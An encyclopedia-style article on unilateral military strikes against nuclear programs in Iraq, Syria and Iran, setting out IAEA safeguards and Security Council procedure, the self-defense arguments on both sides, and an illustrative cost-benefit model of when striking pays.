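# Unilateral military strikes on nuclear programs in place of collective enforcement

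## How nuclear violations are meant to be handled, and the strikes that bypassed the process

A unilateral strike on a nuclear program is an attack on another country's nuclear sites by one state, or a few acting together, without UN Security Council authorization. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants, and in February 2026 the two went to war with Iran. Writers on AI policy now cite these attacks when they discuss how one government might stop a dangerous AI project in another country.

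Governments have a procedure for dealing with a state that may be breaking the rules to build a nuclear weapon. It starts with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. According to the Vienna research center VCDNP (2022), the treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires them to accept safeguards, the declarations, inspections and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not forbid reactors, or even enrichment, as long as the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can track the material.

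### From inspection to referral

Under safeguards, a state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where, gives the IAEA the design of each facility, and lets inspectors in to check both. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors come more often when the material could be turned into a weapon more quickly. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the isotope U-235, the agency aims to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

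Originally, a state didn't have to disclose a new plant until about 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so it could lawfully spend years building a reactor without telling the inspectors. The current rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build. States can also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information, and so a better chance of finding what a state has left out of its declarations. Iran stopped applying both modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

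If ordinary access falls short, the agency can demand a special inspection, but it seldom does. Crail, in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, counted two cases up to 2011: one in Romania in 1992, at the Romanian government's own request, and one in North Korea in 1993, which North Korea refused.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors who find a violation report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 member states, decides whether the accused state has broken its agreement. The decision requires a simple majority of those voting. No member has a veto and abstentions do not count, so a finding can pass with the support of less than half the Board. In 2011, the Board found against Syria by 17 votes to 6, with 11 states abstaining and one absent.

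A noncompliance finding means the Board has decided that a state broke its safeguards agreement. It does not require evidence of a weapon or even of missing material. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran noncompliant for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. It separately found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The inquiry behind the noncompliance finding concerned traces of uranium, which Western officials suspect come from a secret weapons program that ran until 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran maintains that its program is entirely peaceful.

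After finding a state in noncompliance, the Board must call on it to correct the violation immediately. If the state does not, the Board can cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for supplied equipment back, and the agency's full membership can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote. These penalties are mild for a government willing to cheat to get a bomb. The more serious step is referral, in which the Board reports the noncompliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

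Referral is a duty under the Statute, which says the Board "shall" report. The Statute sets no deadline, and the Board has treated the timing as its own choice. In Syria's case, it made the finding and the referral in a single vote. When France, Germany, Britain and the United States proposed the 2025 finding against Iran, they expressly tied it to Article XII.C in a statement published by the UK government (2025), but the referral still took nearly fifteen months. In a later statement, published in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the same four governments recounted the delay meeting by meeting and said the Board had repeatedly "deferred its statutory reporting obligation" to give Iran time to change course. The Board referred Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Diplomats told reporters that Russia, China and Niger voted against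 (Al-Monitor, 2026).

The whole sequence is rare. VCDNP counted six cases of safeguards noncompliance in the agency's history up to 2022.

### What the Security Council can do

Referral puts a case before the Security Council but does not guarantee that the Council will act. The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the United Nations Charter, every member state agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council can impose measures that the IAEA's Board can only request.

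The Security Council's powers to coerce come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A broken safeguards agreement qualifies only if the members decide that it does. They may then call on the parties to accept provisional measures, to keep the situation from getting worse while they deliberate. Article 41 allows the Council to impose sanctions by ordering states to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with the offender. Article 42 allows force by air, sea or land, including blockades, if the Council considers that sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council therefore does not have to try sanctions first.

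The UN Charter provides for governments to place troops at the Security Council's disposal under standing agreements, but no government has ever concluded one. Instead, the Council authorizes willing states to use their own forces, as it did in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

The Council has gone as far as imposing sanctions on Iran. Its resolutions of 2006 to 2010 required Iran to suspend enrichment, and a committee of Council members oversaw the sanctions. States now dispute whether those resolutions are still binding. Russia and China hold that the subject has left the Council's agenda. In March 2026 they objected to a US plan to brief the Council on the committee's work, and Russia demanded a vote on whether the meeting could go ahead. Russia lost the vote 11 to 2, with two abstentions, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

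Russia could lose that vote because it was procedural, and any nine members can pass a procedural decision. Substantive decisions, including those on sanctions and force, also need nine votes, but any of the five permanent members can veto them by voting no. By long practice, an abstention does not block a decision.

A permanent member can use its veto to shield an ally or itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes on measures under Chapter VII. The United States may therefore vote on such measures concerning its own bombing of Iran. After the September 2026 referral, the Council met on 27 October, and Grossi asked Iran for immediate access to its nuclear material. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the referral is generally seen as largely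 symbolic because China and Russia could veto any sanctions.

### When the Charter allows force

Outside this process, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans members from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes.

The Charter allows two exceptions, force that the Council has authorized under Chapter VII and self-defense. Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that invokes this right must immediately report its actions to the Council. The Council authorized none of the strikes on Iraq, Syria or Iran described below, so self-defense is the only exception that could cover them. Lawyers disagree about how far it applies when the feared attack has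 not yet begun.

Much of that disagreement depends on the difference between preemption and prevention. A preemptive strike is meant to stop an attack that is about to happen, as when a government learns that its neighbor's air force will take off at dawn and so bombs the runways at midnight. A preventive strike is aimed at a danger that may arise later, as when a government bombs a half-built reactor because plutonium from it might end up in a warhead in five years.

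Politicians often call both preemptive and preventive strikes "preemptive", which sounds more urgent. The UN Charter uses "preventive" only for action by the United Nations itself, so it doesn't clarify how the terms apply to strikes by individual states.

### Why reactors and enrichment plants are the targets

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting enough of either is the hard part of building one. Less than 1% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A conversion plant turns uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and an enrichment plant spins the gas through rows of centrifuges that raise the U-235 share a little at a time. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, and most of the effort goes into the early stages, so a country with uranium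 at 60% has already done most of the work. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* calls that level "nearly" weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing started in June 2025.

Reactors produce plutonium when some of the uranium in their fuel absorbs neutrons. Chemists can later separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water are well suited to making plutonium because they can run on natural uranium, which doesn't need to be enriched.

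An attacker who wants to destroy a reactor has good reason to do it before the reactor is fueled. Once a reactor has been running, its core contains intensely radioactive waste, which a bomb could scatter over farms and cities far from the target. An unfueled reactor contains no such waste. The IAEA applied the same logic in March 2026. Dawn's *No damage to facilities containing nuclear material in Iran* (2026) reported that the agency found no damage to any Iranian facility containing nuclear material and concluded that there was no risk of a radioactive release.

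Enrichment plants do not impose the same deadline because they hold uranium but no reactor waste. The main danger in a bombed plant is chemical, because uranium hexafluoride forms toxic compounds when it meets water. Grossi told the Board this in June 2025 and added that radiation levels outside the bombed sites at Natanz and Esfahan (also spelled Isfahan) had not changed, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites*.

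### The strikes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was under inspection and had not yet begun operating. Twelve days later the UN Security Council condemned the attack in *Resolution 487* (1981). The resolution's preamble records that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA had testified that they were "satisfactorily applied to date".

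On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert at Al Kibar, which the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. Syria had never declared the site and no inspector had seen it. The agency opened an investigation only after a US briefing in April 2008, and in May 2011 it concluded that the building "was very likely a nuclear reactor". Crail reports that the United States accused Syria of building it to make plutonium for weapons.

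Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, starting the day after the Board's noncompliance finding. The United States joined on 22 June, hitting Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with cruise missiles and with bombs designed to reach deep underground. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working at the time. The attacks also hit four plants that processed uranium or made fuel, an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab that held no nuclear material, and two workshops for making centrifuges, in Karaj and Tehran, which the IAEA had once monitored under the 2015 nuclear deal.

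The three enrichment plants were under safeguards, and inspectors had been inside Fordow as recently as 14 May. But the agency had had no access to the workshops where Iran produced centrifuges since February 2021. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, which inspectors were due to examine that June, but they called off the visit. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, although Iran had told it that the site had also been attacked.

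On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel opened a much wider war on Iran. The first day's attacks killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Most of the targets were military, such as command posts, air defenses, missile sites and airfields, but nuclear sites were also hit. By 3 March, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. In mid-March a strike destroyed a structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station. On 27 March attacks disabled the heavy water production plant at Khondab and, by Iran's account, also hit a plant at Ardakan that makes yellowcake, the uranium concentrate that enrichment starts from. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* lists both attacks and notes that the Khondab plant contained no declared nuclear material.

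Natanz had been closed to inspectors since the bombing of June 2025, but Bushehr had stayed open. The agency stopped its remaining work in Iran when the war began, then returned to Bushehr for three days at the start of June 2026.

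## The case for striking when the Security Council will not act

Governments that bomb another country's nuclear sites usually claim the UN Charter's exception for self-defense, which they say covers a danger that has not yet become an attack. Their supporters often add that somebody has to keep nuclear weapons away from dangerous governments and that the Security Council won't. The self-defense claim depends mainly on how grave and how close the threat was, while the supporters' argument depends just as much on what the Council would have done if the attacking government had waited.

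### Osirak and the Begin doctrine

The day after the 1981 raid, Israel's ambassador to the UN, Yehuda Blum, sent the Council an announcement from the Israeli government, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). The government said reliable sources had told it that Iraq meant to use Osirak to make atomic bombs, with Israel as the target. It said Iraq would start the reactor at the beginning of July or of September. An attack after that, it argued, would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of people, and no Israeli government could order such an attack. It concluded that if Israel had waited, it would have had to watch while Iraq built the bombs.

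The deadline therefore came from the reactor's startup and had little to do with the date of any Iraqi attack. In his 12 June speech defending the raid, Blum put the bomb some years off (UN Security Council, 1981). Iraq's supplier had promised about 80 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, had delivered 12 kg and was about to send another 24 kg. Blum said the combined 36 kg was enough for one bomb. Iraq could also have used the reactor to make plutonium, at a rate of about one bomb a year. By either route, Blum expected Iraq to be capable of building nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s. He added that Israel had left two smaller Iraqi reactors alone because they were already operating, which fits the government's account of why it could not wait.

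Blum called the raid self-defense under Article 51. Because Iraq had not attacked, he quoted Humphrey Waldock, by then president of the International Court of Justice, who had said in 1952 that making a state wait for "the first and perhaps fatal blow" would be a travesty of the Charter's purposes. Blum also argued that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and so could not claim the protections of peace. The Christian Science Monitor's *A legal defense of the Israeli raid* also relies on this state of war. The British government rejected that argument because Iraq had not actively fought Israel since 1973, according to Hansard (1981).

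Israel also said it had tried diplomacy. On 17 July 1980, Prime Minister Menachem Begin spent a whole meeting with the US ambassador on his fear that Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons, and asked him to pass an emotional personal message to President Jimmy Carter. The ambassador described the meeting in a cable released by the National Security Archive (1981). Blum told the Council that Israel had repeatedly pressed the European suppliers and had raised the matter in the General Assembly. He did not list any request for the Security Council to deal with the reactor.

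The announcement of 8 June ended with a promise that applied beyond Iraq: "under no circumstances" would Israel "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" against its people. Begin repeated the promise at a press conference, and it became known as the Begin doctrine. He called the attack "a precedent for every future government in Israel" in a CBS interview a few days after the raid, quoted by The Jerusalem Post. He also said Israel would destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it, though he thought rebuilding would take many years, according to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*.

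Later Israeli governments treated the doctrine as policy. In 2007 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert rejected President George W. Bush's advice to leave the Syrian reactor to the UN. In June 2025 Israel's military spokesman made clear that Israel had attacked Iran under the same doctrine, The Jerusalem Post reported.

The doctrine applies when an enemy is developing a nuclear weapon, and it does not mention inspectors, treaties or the Security Council. It covered Iraq, which the IAEA said was meeting its safeguards obligations; Syria, which had hidden its reactor; and Iran, which the agency's Board had just found noncompliant. A government that follows the doctrine therefore does not need a noncompliance finding before it strikes, though it may welcome one.

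Many senior Israelis opposed the 1981 raid. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*, by Mark Regev, a former adviser to the prime minister, names the deputy prime minister, the heads of Mossad and military intelligence, and two former defense ministers. They feared for the new peace with Egypt and for relations with Washington, which did later suspend F-16 deliveries. They also expected Iraq to build another reactor and protect it better. Regev concedes they were right that Iraq would try again, but argues that the raid delayed its program. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and postwar inspections kept it from ever getting one. How much the raid contributed to that outcome is disputed, but the argument for striking requires only that a strike delay a program long enough for something else to stop it.

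Regev also mentions a more awkward deadline, an Israeli election that was weeks away. Begin admitted that he chose the date partly because he feared that Shimon Peres would win and shelve the plan.

### What the letters of 2025 and 2026 claim

Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council, so Israel and the United States have put their reasons for attacking Iran in writing. Israel reported its attack in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa’ar, 2025), and the United States followed with *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (UN Security Council, 2025). Both governments wrote again after the wider war began. The American text is *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (UN Security Council, 2026), and *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) describes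 the Israeli one.

These letters combine several claims that would justify different actions. The broadest is that a war with Iran was already under way. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, and in its letter of June 2025 the United States called the Israeli attack "the latest stage of this international armed conflict". If that is right, Israel did not have to show that another Iranian attack was imminent, because a country already at war does not have to justify each new battle.

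Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces in full the State Department memo that takes this argument furthest. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Laws of war* (2026) identifies its author as Reed Rubinstein, the department's legal adviser. Rubinstein argues that although the fighting stopped in June 2025, the war was still going on in February 2026, because nobody had declared it over, the ceasefire was meant to make room for talks, and all sides kept planning to fight. In his view, the pause therefore lacked the "stability" and "permanence" that mark the end of a conflict. He writes that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". For the rule that imminence need not be proved afresh, he quotes a 2016 speech by an earlier legal adviser, Brian Egan. Egan applied the rule to armed groups, and Rubinstein extends it to wars between states.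 Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* replies that this confuses the law on starting wars with the law on fighting them.

Defenders disagree about when the conflict began, which matters because self-defense requires something to defend against. Law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, writing about the June 2025 attack in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Israel’s attack on Iran’s nuclear weapons program is fully justified*, date the conflict to April 2024 at the latest. Zipperstein and Tucker, in *The Legality of Operation “Rising Lion”*, date it to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but grant that Iran's legal responsibility is debatable if press accounts overstated its role in that attack. The American letter of June 2025 describes almost 47 years of armed attacks on Israel.

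If a war really was under way, an enrichment plant was one military target among others, and it doesn't matter whether the Council had failed. But this argument can't justify a strike to stop a bomb program in a country the attacker isn't already fighting.

Iran had not attacked American territory in June 2025, and the American letter justifies the strikes as collective defense of Israel. It describes them as "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". This justification depends on Israel's own claim, because if Israel was not lawfully defending itself, the United States had no lawful defense to join. The 2026 letter puts America's own defense first, citing more than 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. It has the far wider aims of protecting American forces, allies and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

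The most far-reaching claim is that this was the last chance. In his letter, Sa'ar called the June 2025 attack "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". Lawyers who accept self-defense before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent, which most people would take to mean soon. Under the last-chance argument, what matters is how soon the defender will lose the ability to prevent the attack. Suppose a country needs another year to finish a bomb, but next month will move the remaining work into a mountain that no weapon can reach. A strike this month would be far too early under the ordinary test but timely under the last-chance test, because a later strike could not reach the work.

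Rubinstein's memo adopts this reading in a footnote, though its main argument does not need it. Rubinstein argues that making a state wait until a nuclear missile is ready would "render self-defense futile", and would have lawyers consider how destructive the weapon is, how the government behind it has behaved, and whether a later opportunity is likely. The memo takes these factors from a 2012 article on attacks by non-state actors by Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government legal adviser. Corn and Kittrie also use Bethlehem and add evidence about timing. A study that one of them co-wrote estimated that Iran was a week from having the material for a weapon, and American and Israeli intelligence had found that work on a nuclear trigger had sped up. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* also judges the threat imminent, on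 either the temporal or the wider reading of the word.

In a letter of March 2026, less than nine months after the June 2025 strikes, Israel warned that force would soon be unable to stop Iran's nuclear and missile programs, according to Meletis. The judgment that June 2025 was the last chance to act may have been wrong, or the bombing may have temporarily restored the chance to stop the programs by force. The second explanation is more favorable to those who carried out the strikes, but it implies that they may need to repeat a last resort.

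All the letters say that diplomatic options had run out. The American letter of June 2025 accuses Iran of refusing to negotiate in good faith or to stop enriching beyond civilian needs, and the 2026 letter says peaceful measures had "once again been attempted and exhausted". Corn and Kittrie point to the IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, which described the agency's efforts as "at an impasse" and listed urgent steps for Iran. Iran responded by announcing more enrichment, and Israel attacked the next day. The claim is harder to sustain for 2026 because, as Just Security notes, Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week.

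The peaceful measures in these letters are mostly negotiations with Washington. Neither the two American letters nor Sa'ar's claim that the Security Council had refused a request to act against Iran's program. The argument that the strikers did the Council's job appears elsewhere. AFP's *US, Israel defend strikes at UN as Iran alleges 'war crime'* (2026) reports that on the first day of the 2026 war, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, reminded the Council of UN resolutions that Iran had ignored and said that "where the UN lacks moral clarity" the United States would supply it.

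*Legal Position* (2026), from the Israeli legal group Jerusalem Institute of Justice, goes furthest in defending such strikes. It describes the war as "a law-enforcing measure of last resort", which the two governments took while collective security "remained paralyzed". The institute treats the Syrian case as the model because, in its view, Israel struck first in 2007 and the IAEA's finding four years later vindicated it. The institute also says Iran had reached a "breakout capacity of zero" by February 2026, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium at the time.

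### Why a state may prefer war now

The Japan Times' *An Israeli strike on Iran would backfire* (2012) quotes Begin telling Israelis two days after the raid that he had chosen to act "now, not later, because later may be too late, perhaps forever". In Time's *From the Soul*, he describes the alternative as staying passive and losing "the last opportunity". Begin invoked the Holocaust constantly that week, but a government less moved by its memory could have reached the same conclusion.

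War wastes lives and money, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a settlement acceptable to everyone today may still collapse because one side will have good reason to break it later.

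Suppose that in 1981 Saddam Hussein had sincerely offered to leave Israel in peace if it let Iraq finish its reactor. Five years later, with a few bombs, he could have demanded better terms, and no court or police force would have held him to the old ones. Knowing this, Israel could have preferred a short air raid in 1981 to a much weaker position in 1986, even if both countries would have gained from a binding promise from Saddam.

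War can follow even when both sides are rational and judge each other's strength correctly. The coming shift in power has to be large compared with the losses from fighting now, and any promise of restraint has to be unenforceable. Acquiring a nuclear weapon is about as large a shift as a small state can make. The NPT is a promise not to make that shift at all. If inspectors reliably caught cheating and the Security Council reliably stopped it, the promise would be worth something and the reason for striking would mostly disappear. A government that expects the Council to do nothing has the same reason to strike that Begin had.

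### When striking pays: an illustrative example

A small calculation shows how much that expectation has to carry. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for Iraq, Syria or Iran. Let:

- q be the chance that a hostile state gets a bomb if nobody acts
- c be the chance that it gets one if collective enforcement works
- e be the chance that collective enforcement works
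- s be the chance that it gets a bomb after a strike
- K be the cost of the strike, as a share of the harm the bomb would do

If the threatened state holds its fire, enforcement works with probability e and leaves a chance c of a bomb. It fails with probability 1 − e and leaves the chance at q. The overall chance of a bomb is (1 − e)q + ec. A strike replaces that with s, at a cost of K. Striking pays when the reduction in risk is greater than the cost:

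(1 − e)q + ec − s > K

Suppose a state has a 60% chance of getting a bomb if collective enforcement fails, a 10% chance if it works, and a 30% chance after a strike. Suppose also that the strike's other harms are as bad as a 15-point increase in the chance of a bomb. If enforcement has a 20% chance of working, waiting leaves a 50% chance of a bomb. A strike cuts that by 20 points, which outweighs its harms. If enforcement has a 40% chance of working, waiting leaves a 40% chance of a bomb, and a strike cuts that by only 10 points, which does not outweigh them. On these numbers, striking is better only if enforcement has less than a 30% chance of working.

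Now suppose that bombing works less well and s is 0.5. Even if the Council is certain to fail, the strike lowers the chance of a bomb only from 0.6 to 0.5, which is less than it costs. It never pays. In general, e has to be below (q − s − K) / (q − c). With q at 0.6 and c at 0.1, that gives:

| Chance of a bomb after a strike (s) | Low cost (K = 0.05) | Medium cost (K = 0.15) | High cost (K = 0.30) |
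|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | pays if e is below 0.9 | pays if e is below 0.7 | pays if e is below 0.4 |
| 0.3 | pays if e is below 0.5 | pays if e is below 0.3 | never pays |
| 0.5 | pays if e is below 0.1 | never pays | never pays |

Even if the Council is useless, a strike is worthwhile only if it does enough good to outweigh its harm. On these figures, each 0.05 increase in either s or K lowers the break-even value of e by 0.1.

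The strikers' letters are largely about q, the danger if nobody acts, and include page after page of Iranian threats. A high q helps their case less than it seems to, because a government bent on getting a bomb is also more likely to rebuild after an attack. Evidence that raises q therefore tends to raise s also, and the gap between them may hardly change. The dispute then depends on e, s and K.

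People who agree on every fact about a strike can still disagree about K, the harm the strike causes divided by the harm it is meant to prevent. Israel compares the harm of a war with national annihilation, which makes almost any K look small. A country that expects an Iranian bomb to go unused divides by a much smaller harm. Much of the harm from a strike also falls on people who had no part in the decision. Iran's ambassador told the Council on 28 February 2026 that the day's attacks had killed more than 100 children at a school in Minab, AFP reported. Begin's 1981 announcement in effect argued that K was low in June and would be enormous once the reactor was running.

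The value of s depends on how far ahead one looks. An attack that delays a bomb by ten years brings s close to zero over five years but may not change it over thirty. Regev's case for delay assumes that something useful will happen in the meantime. If the striker has to return every few years, as Begin said Israel would, it also incurs K each time.

The calculation also assumes that a government must strike now or never. Often it could give the Council six months and strike afterward. If the later strike would be just as likely to succeed and do no more harm, waiting loses little and might make the attack unnecessary. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that this is the last chance, because a later strike would be impossible or wouldn't work.

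A strike may also change e in later cases, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose e is 0.1, so that with the original figures the strike comes out ahead by 0.10. If the attack makes governments less willing to work through the Council, and e falls by 0.2 in one later case of the same kind where nobody strikes, the chance of a bomb there rises by 0.10. That cancels the gain, and a second such case would produce a net loss. A strike might also have the opposite effect. Rubinstein argues in a memo that a rule against early strikes would "undermine deterrence and reward aggression", which implies that bombing one program discourages the next.

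The test also leaves out legality. A strike can pass it and still violate Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which does not let a state use force merely because it judges that the benefits would outweigh the harms.

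## The case that only the Security Council may authorize such force

The legal argument against these strikes starts with the wording of Article 51, which allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". If none has occurred, a government that fears a neighbor's nuclear program has to persuade the Security Council to act. The Council may well refuse, but people who make this argument accept that risk because they think letting each government decide for itself is more dangerous.

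### What counts as an armed attack

The strictest reading takes Article 51 literally. Mary Ellen O'Connell, in Verfassungsblog's *U.S. Attacks on Iran* (2025), describes self-defense as a right to "halt and repel" an attack. In her view, a state with evidence that an attack is under way may respond on the attacker's territory before the missiles land, but it may not respond to an attack that is only predicted, however terrible it would be. She quotes the American lawyer Louis Henkin, who wanted the Charter's rules to be "as independent as possible of judgments of degree and of issues of fact", so that governments could not easily bend them.

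Lawyers who argue that a state may use force slightly before it is attacked usually rely on the *Caroline* incident. In December 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River at night and seized the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels. The raiders set it on fire and sent it toward the falls, and at least one American died. Britain called this self-defense. In 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a need to act that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that the raiders had done nothing excessive. The next year Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted Webster's principle and insisted that the raid had met it.

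Lawyers have drawn two main tests from Webster's phrase. Necessity means that nothing short of force would work ("no choice of means"), and immediacy means that the attack is too close to leave time for anything else. The force must also be proportionate, meaning no greater than the danger requires. The *Caroline* is an odd precedent for a right to strike first, since the rebels were already fighting when the British burned their supply boat, and no general treaty then banned war. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) calls it debatable whether even a first strike that meets these tests is lawful today.

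Under both the strict reading and the *Caroline* test, having or wanting a dangerous weapon does not make a country a lawful target. The United States took this position on Osirak in 1981, in a statement quoted by Just Security, saying that a country's power to harm its neighbor, or even wipe it out, was not in itself "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". If it were, every nuclear-armed country would be a lawful target for every country within its range. In a letter from 10 Downing Street (1981), Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told two defenders of the raid that their reasoning would also justify an unprovoked Iraqi attack on an Israeli reactor, which she would have condemned just as firmly.

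Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Middle East Eye summarizes, says most of the legal profession considers a right to strike at distant threats "legally untenable". A few lawyers defend such a right.

### The claims about Iran

Israel's letter of June 2025 described imminent Iranian attacks, but US intelligence agencies did not describe an imminent nuclear attack. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith 2025) reports that early that year the agencies believed Iran could turn its uranium into weapons material within days. They also believed Iran had not decided to build a nuclear warhead and would need at least a year to fit one to a ballistic missile.

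Iran could still have attacked with ordinary missiles, as it had in 2024. But Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, finds no sign that Iranian forces were preparing to do so in the days before 13 June. She also points out that Israel bombed targets deep inside Iran, which makes it hard to describe the operation as a response to the armed groups Iran supports elsewhere. Article 51 requires states to report immediately, but Israel took four days to do so and did not explicitly cite the article.

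A state already at war must still follow the law on when it may resort to force, as well as the law on how to fight. Defenders of the strikes on Iran claim that a war was already under way, and Iran and Israel had indeed exchanged fire in 2024. But Just Security points out that Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014 and still broke the Charter with its later attack. Defenders of the strikes would have trouble explaining why their theory doesn't also excuse that attack.

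A country defending itself in a continuing war doesn't need a new legal basis for every strike. But Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war who is fairly sympathetic to Israel's position, would require one after "a significant shift in the nature of the conflict". His example, quoted by Xu, is the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites after a lull.

The legal case for striking Iran became weaker in 2026, partly because of the reported success of the June 2025 strikes. The US defense secretary had said that those strikes led to a ceasefire and ended the war, and in 2026 the United States sent new notices to Congress and the Security Council. The Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen had defended the June 2025 operation by arguing that Iran, through its armed groups, was taking part in a continuing attack on Israel. In Just Security's *The International Community at a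 Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they find that position much harder to hold for 2026, because ceasefires had ended or sharply reduced the fighting on every front and, by all accounts, the earlier bombing had set back Iran's nuclear program.

The American claim to be defending Israel also requires that Israel had suffered an armed attack and asked for help. Iranian missiles hit Israeli cities after 13 June 2025, but Iran fired them in response to Israel's attack. Xu argues that an aggressor can't treat the victim's reply as the armed attack that justifies its own war. Otherwise, Article 51 would protect whichever state struck first.

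In March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio offered a different argument, which he later retracted. He said Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces, so the United States had to act first. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D’Alessandra, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Eliav Lieblich's answer that a state can't preempt the response to an attack it is helping to carry out. Lieblich says the state must first stop helping and use whatever influence it has to stop its ally. American intelligence had helped Israel kill Khamenei in the opening attack.

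O'Connell also reads necessity as requiring that force have a reasonable chance of achieving its defensive purpose. In her view, Iran's retaliation in June 2025 was also unlawful, because its missiles could not have protected it from Israel or the United States. On this reading, a government that bombs a nuclear program without good reason to expect the bombing to work breaks the law even if the threat is real.

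### Whether "imminent" can mean the last chance

Nicholas Tsagourias, writing for the Lieber Institute, makes the best case for a wider reading of imminence. Webster's test suits dangers a defender can see coming, such as an army gathering at a border. A nuclear program may give no such warning, and after a nuclear strike nobody may be left to exercise the right of self-defense. Tsagourias therefore favors the last-chance test.

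Tsagourias draws on the *Chatham House Principles*, a statement by a group of international lawyers. The principles make imminence depend on the nature of the threat and on whether the defender can still deal with it. They list much the same factors as Rubinstein's memo, and add whether the other state has the weapon or only the parts for one. Tsagourias adds that the International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, recognized every state's "fundamental right" to survival. He quotes Grossi's April 2025 statement that Iran was "months, not years" from a weapon as evidence about Iran.

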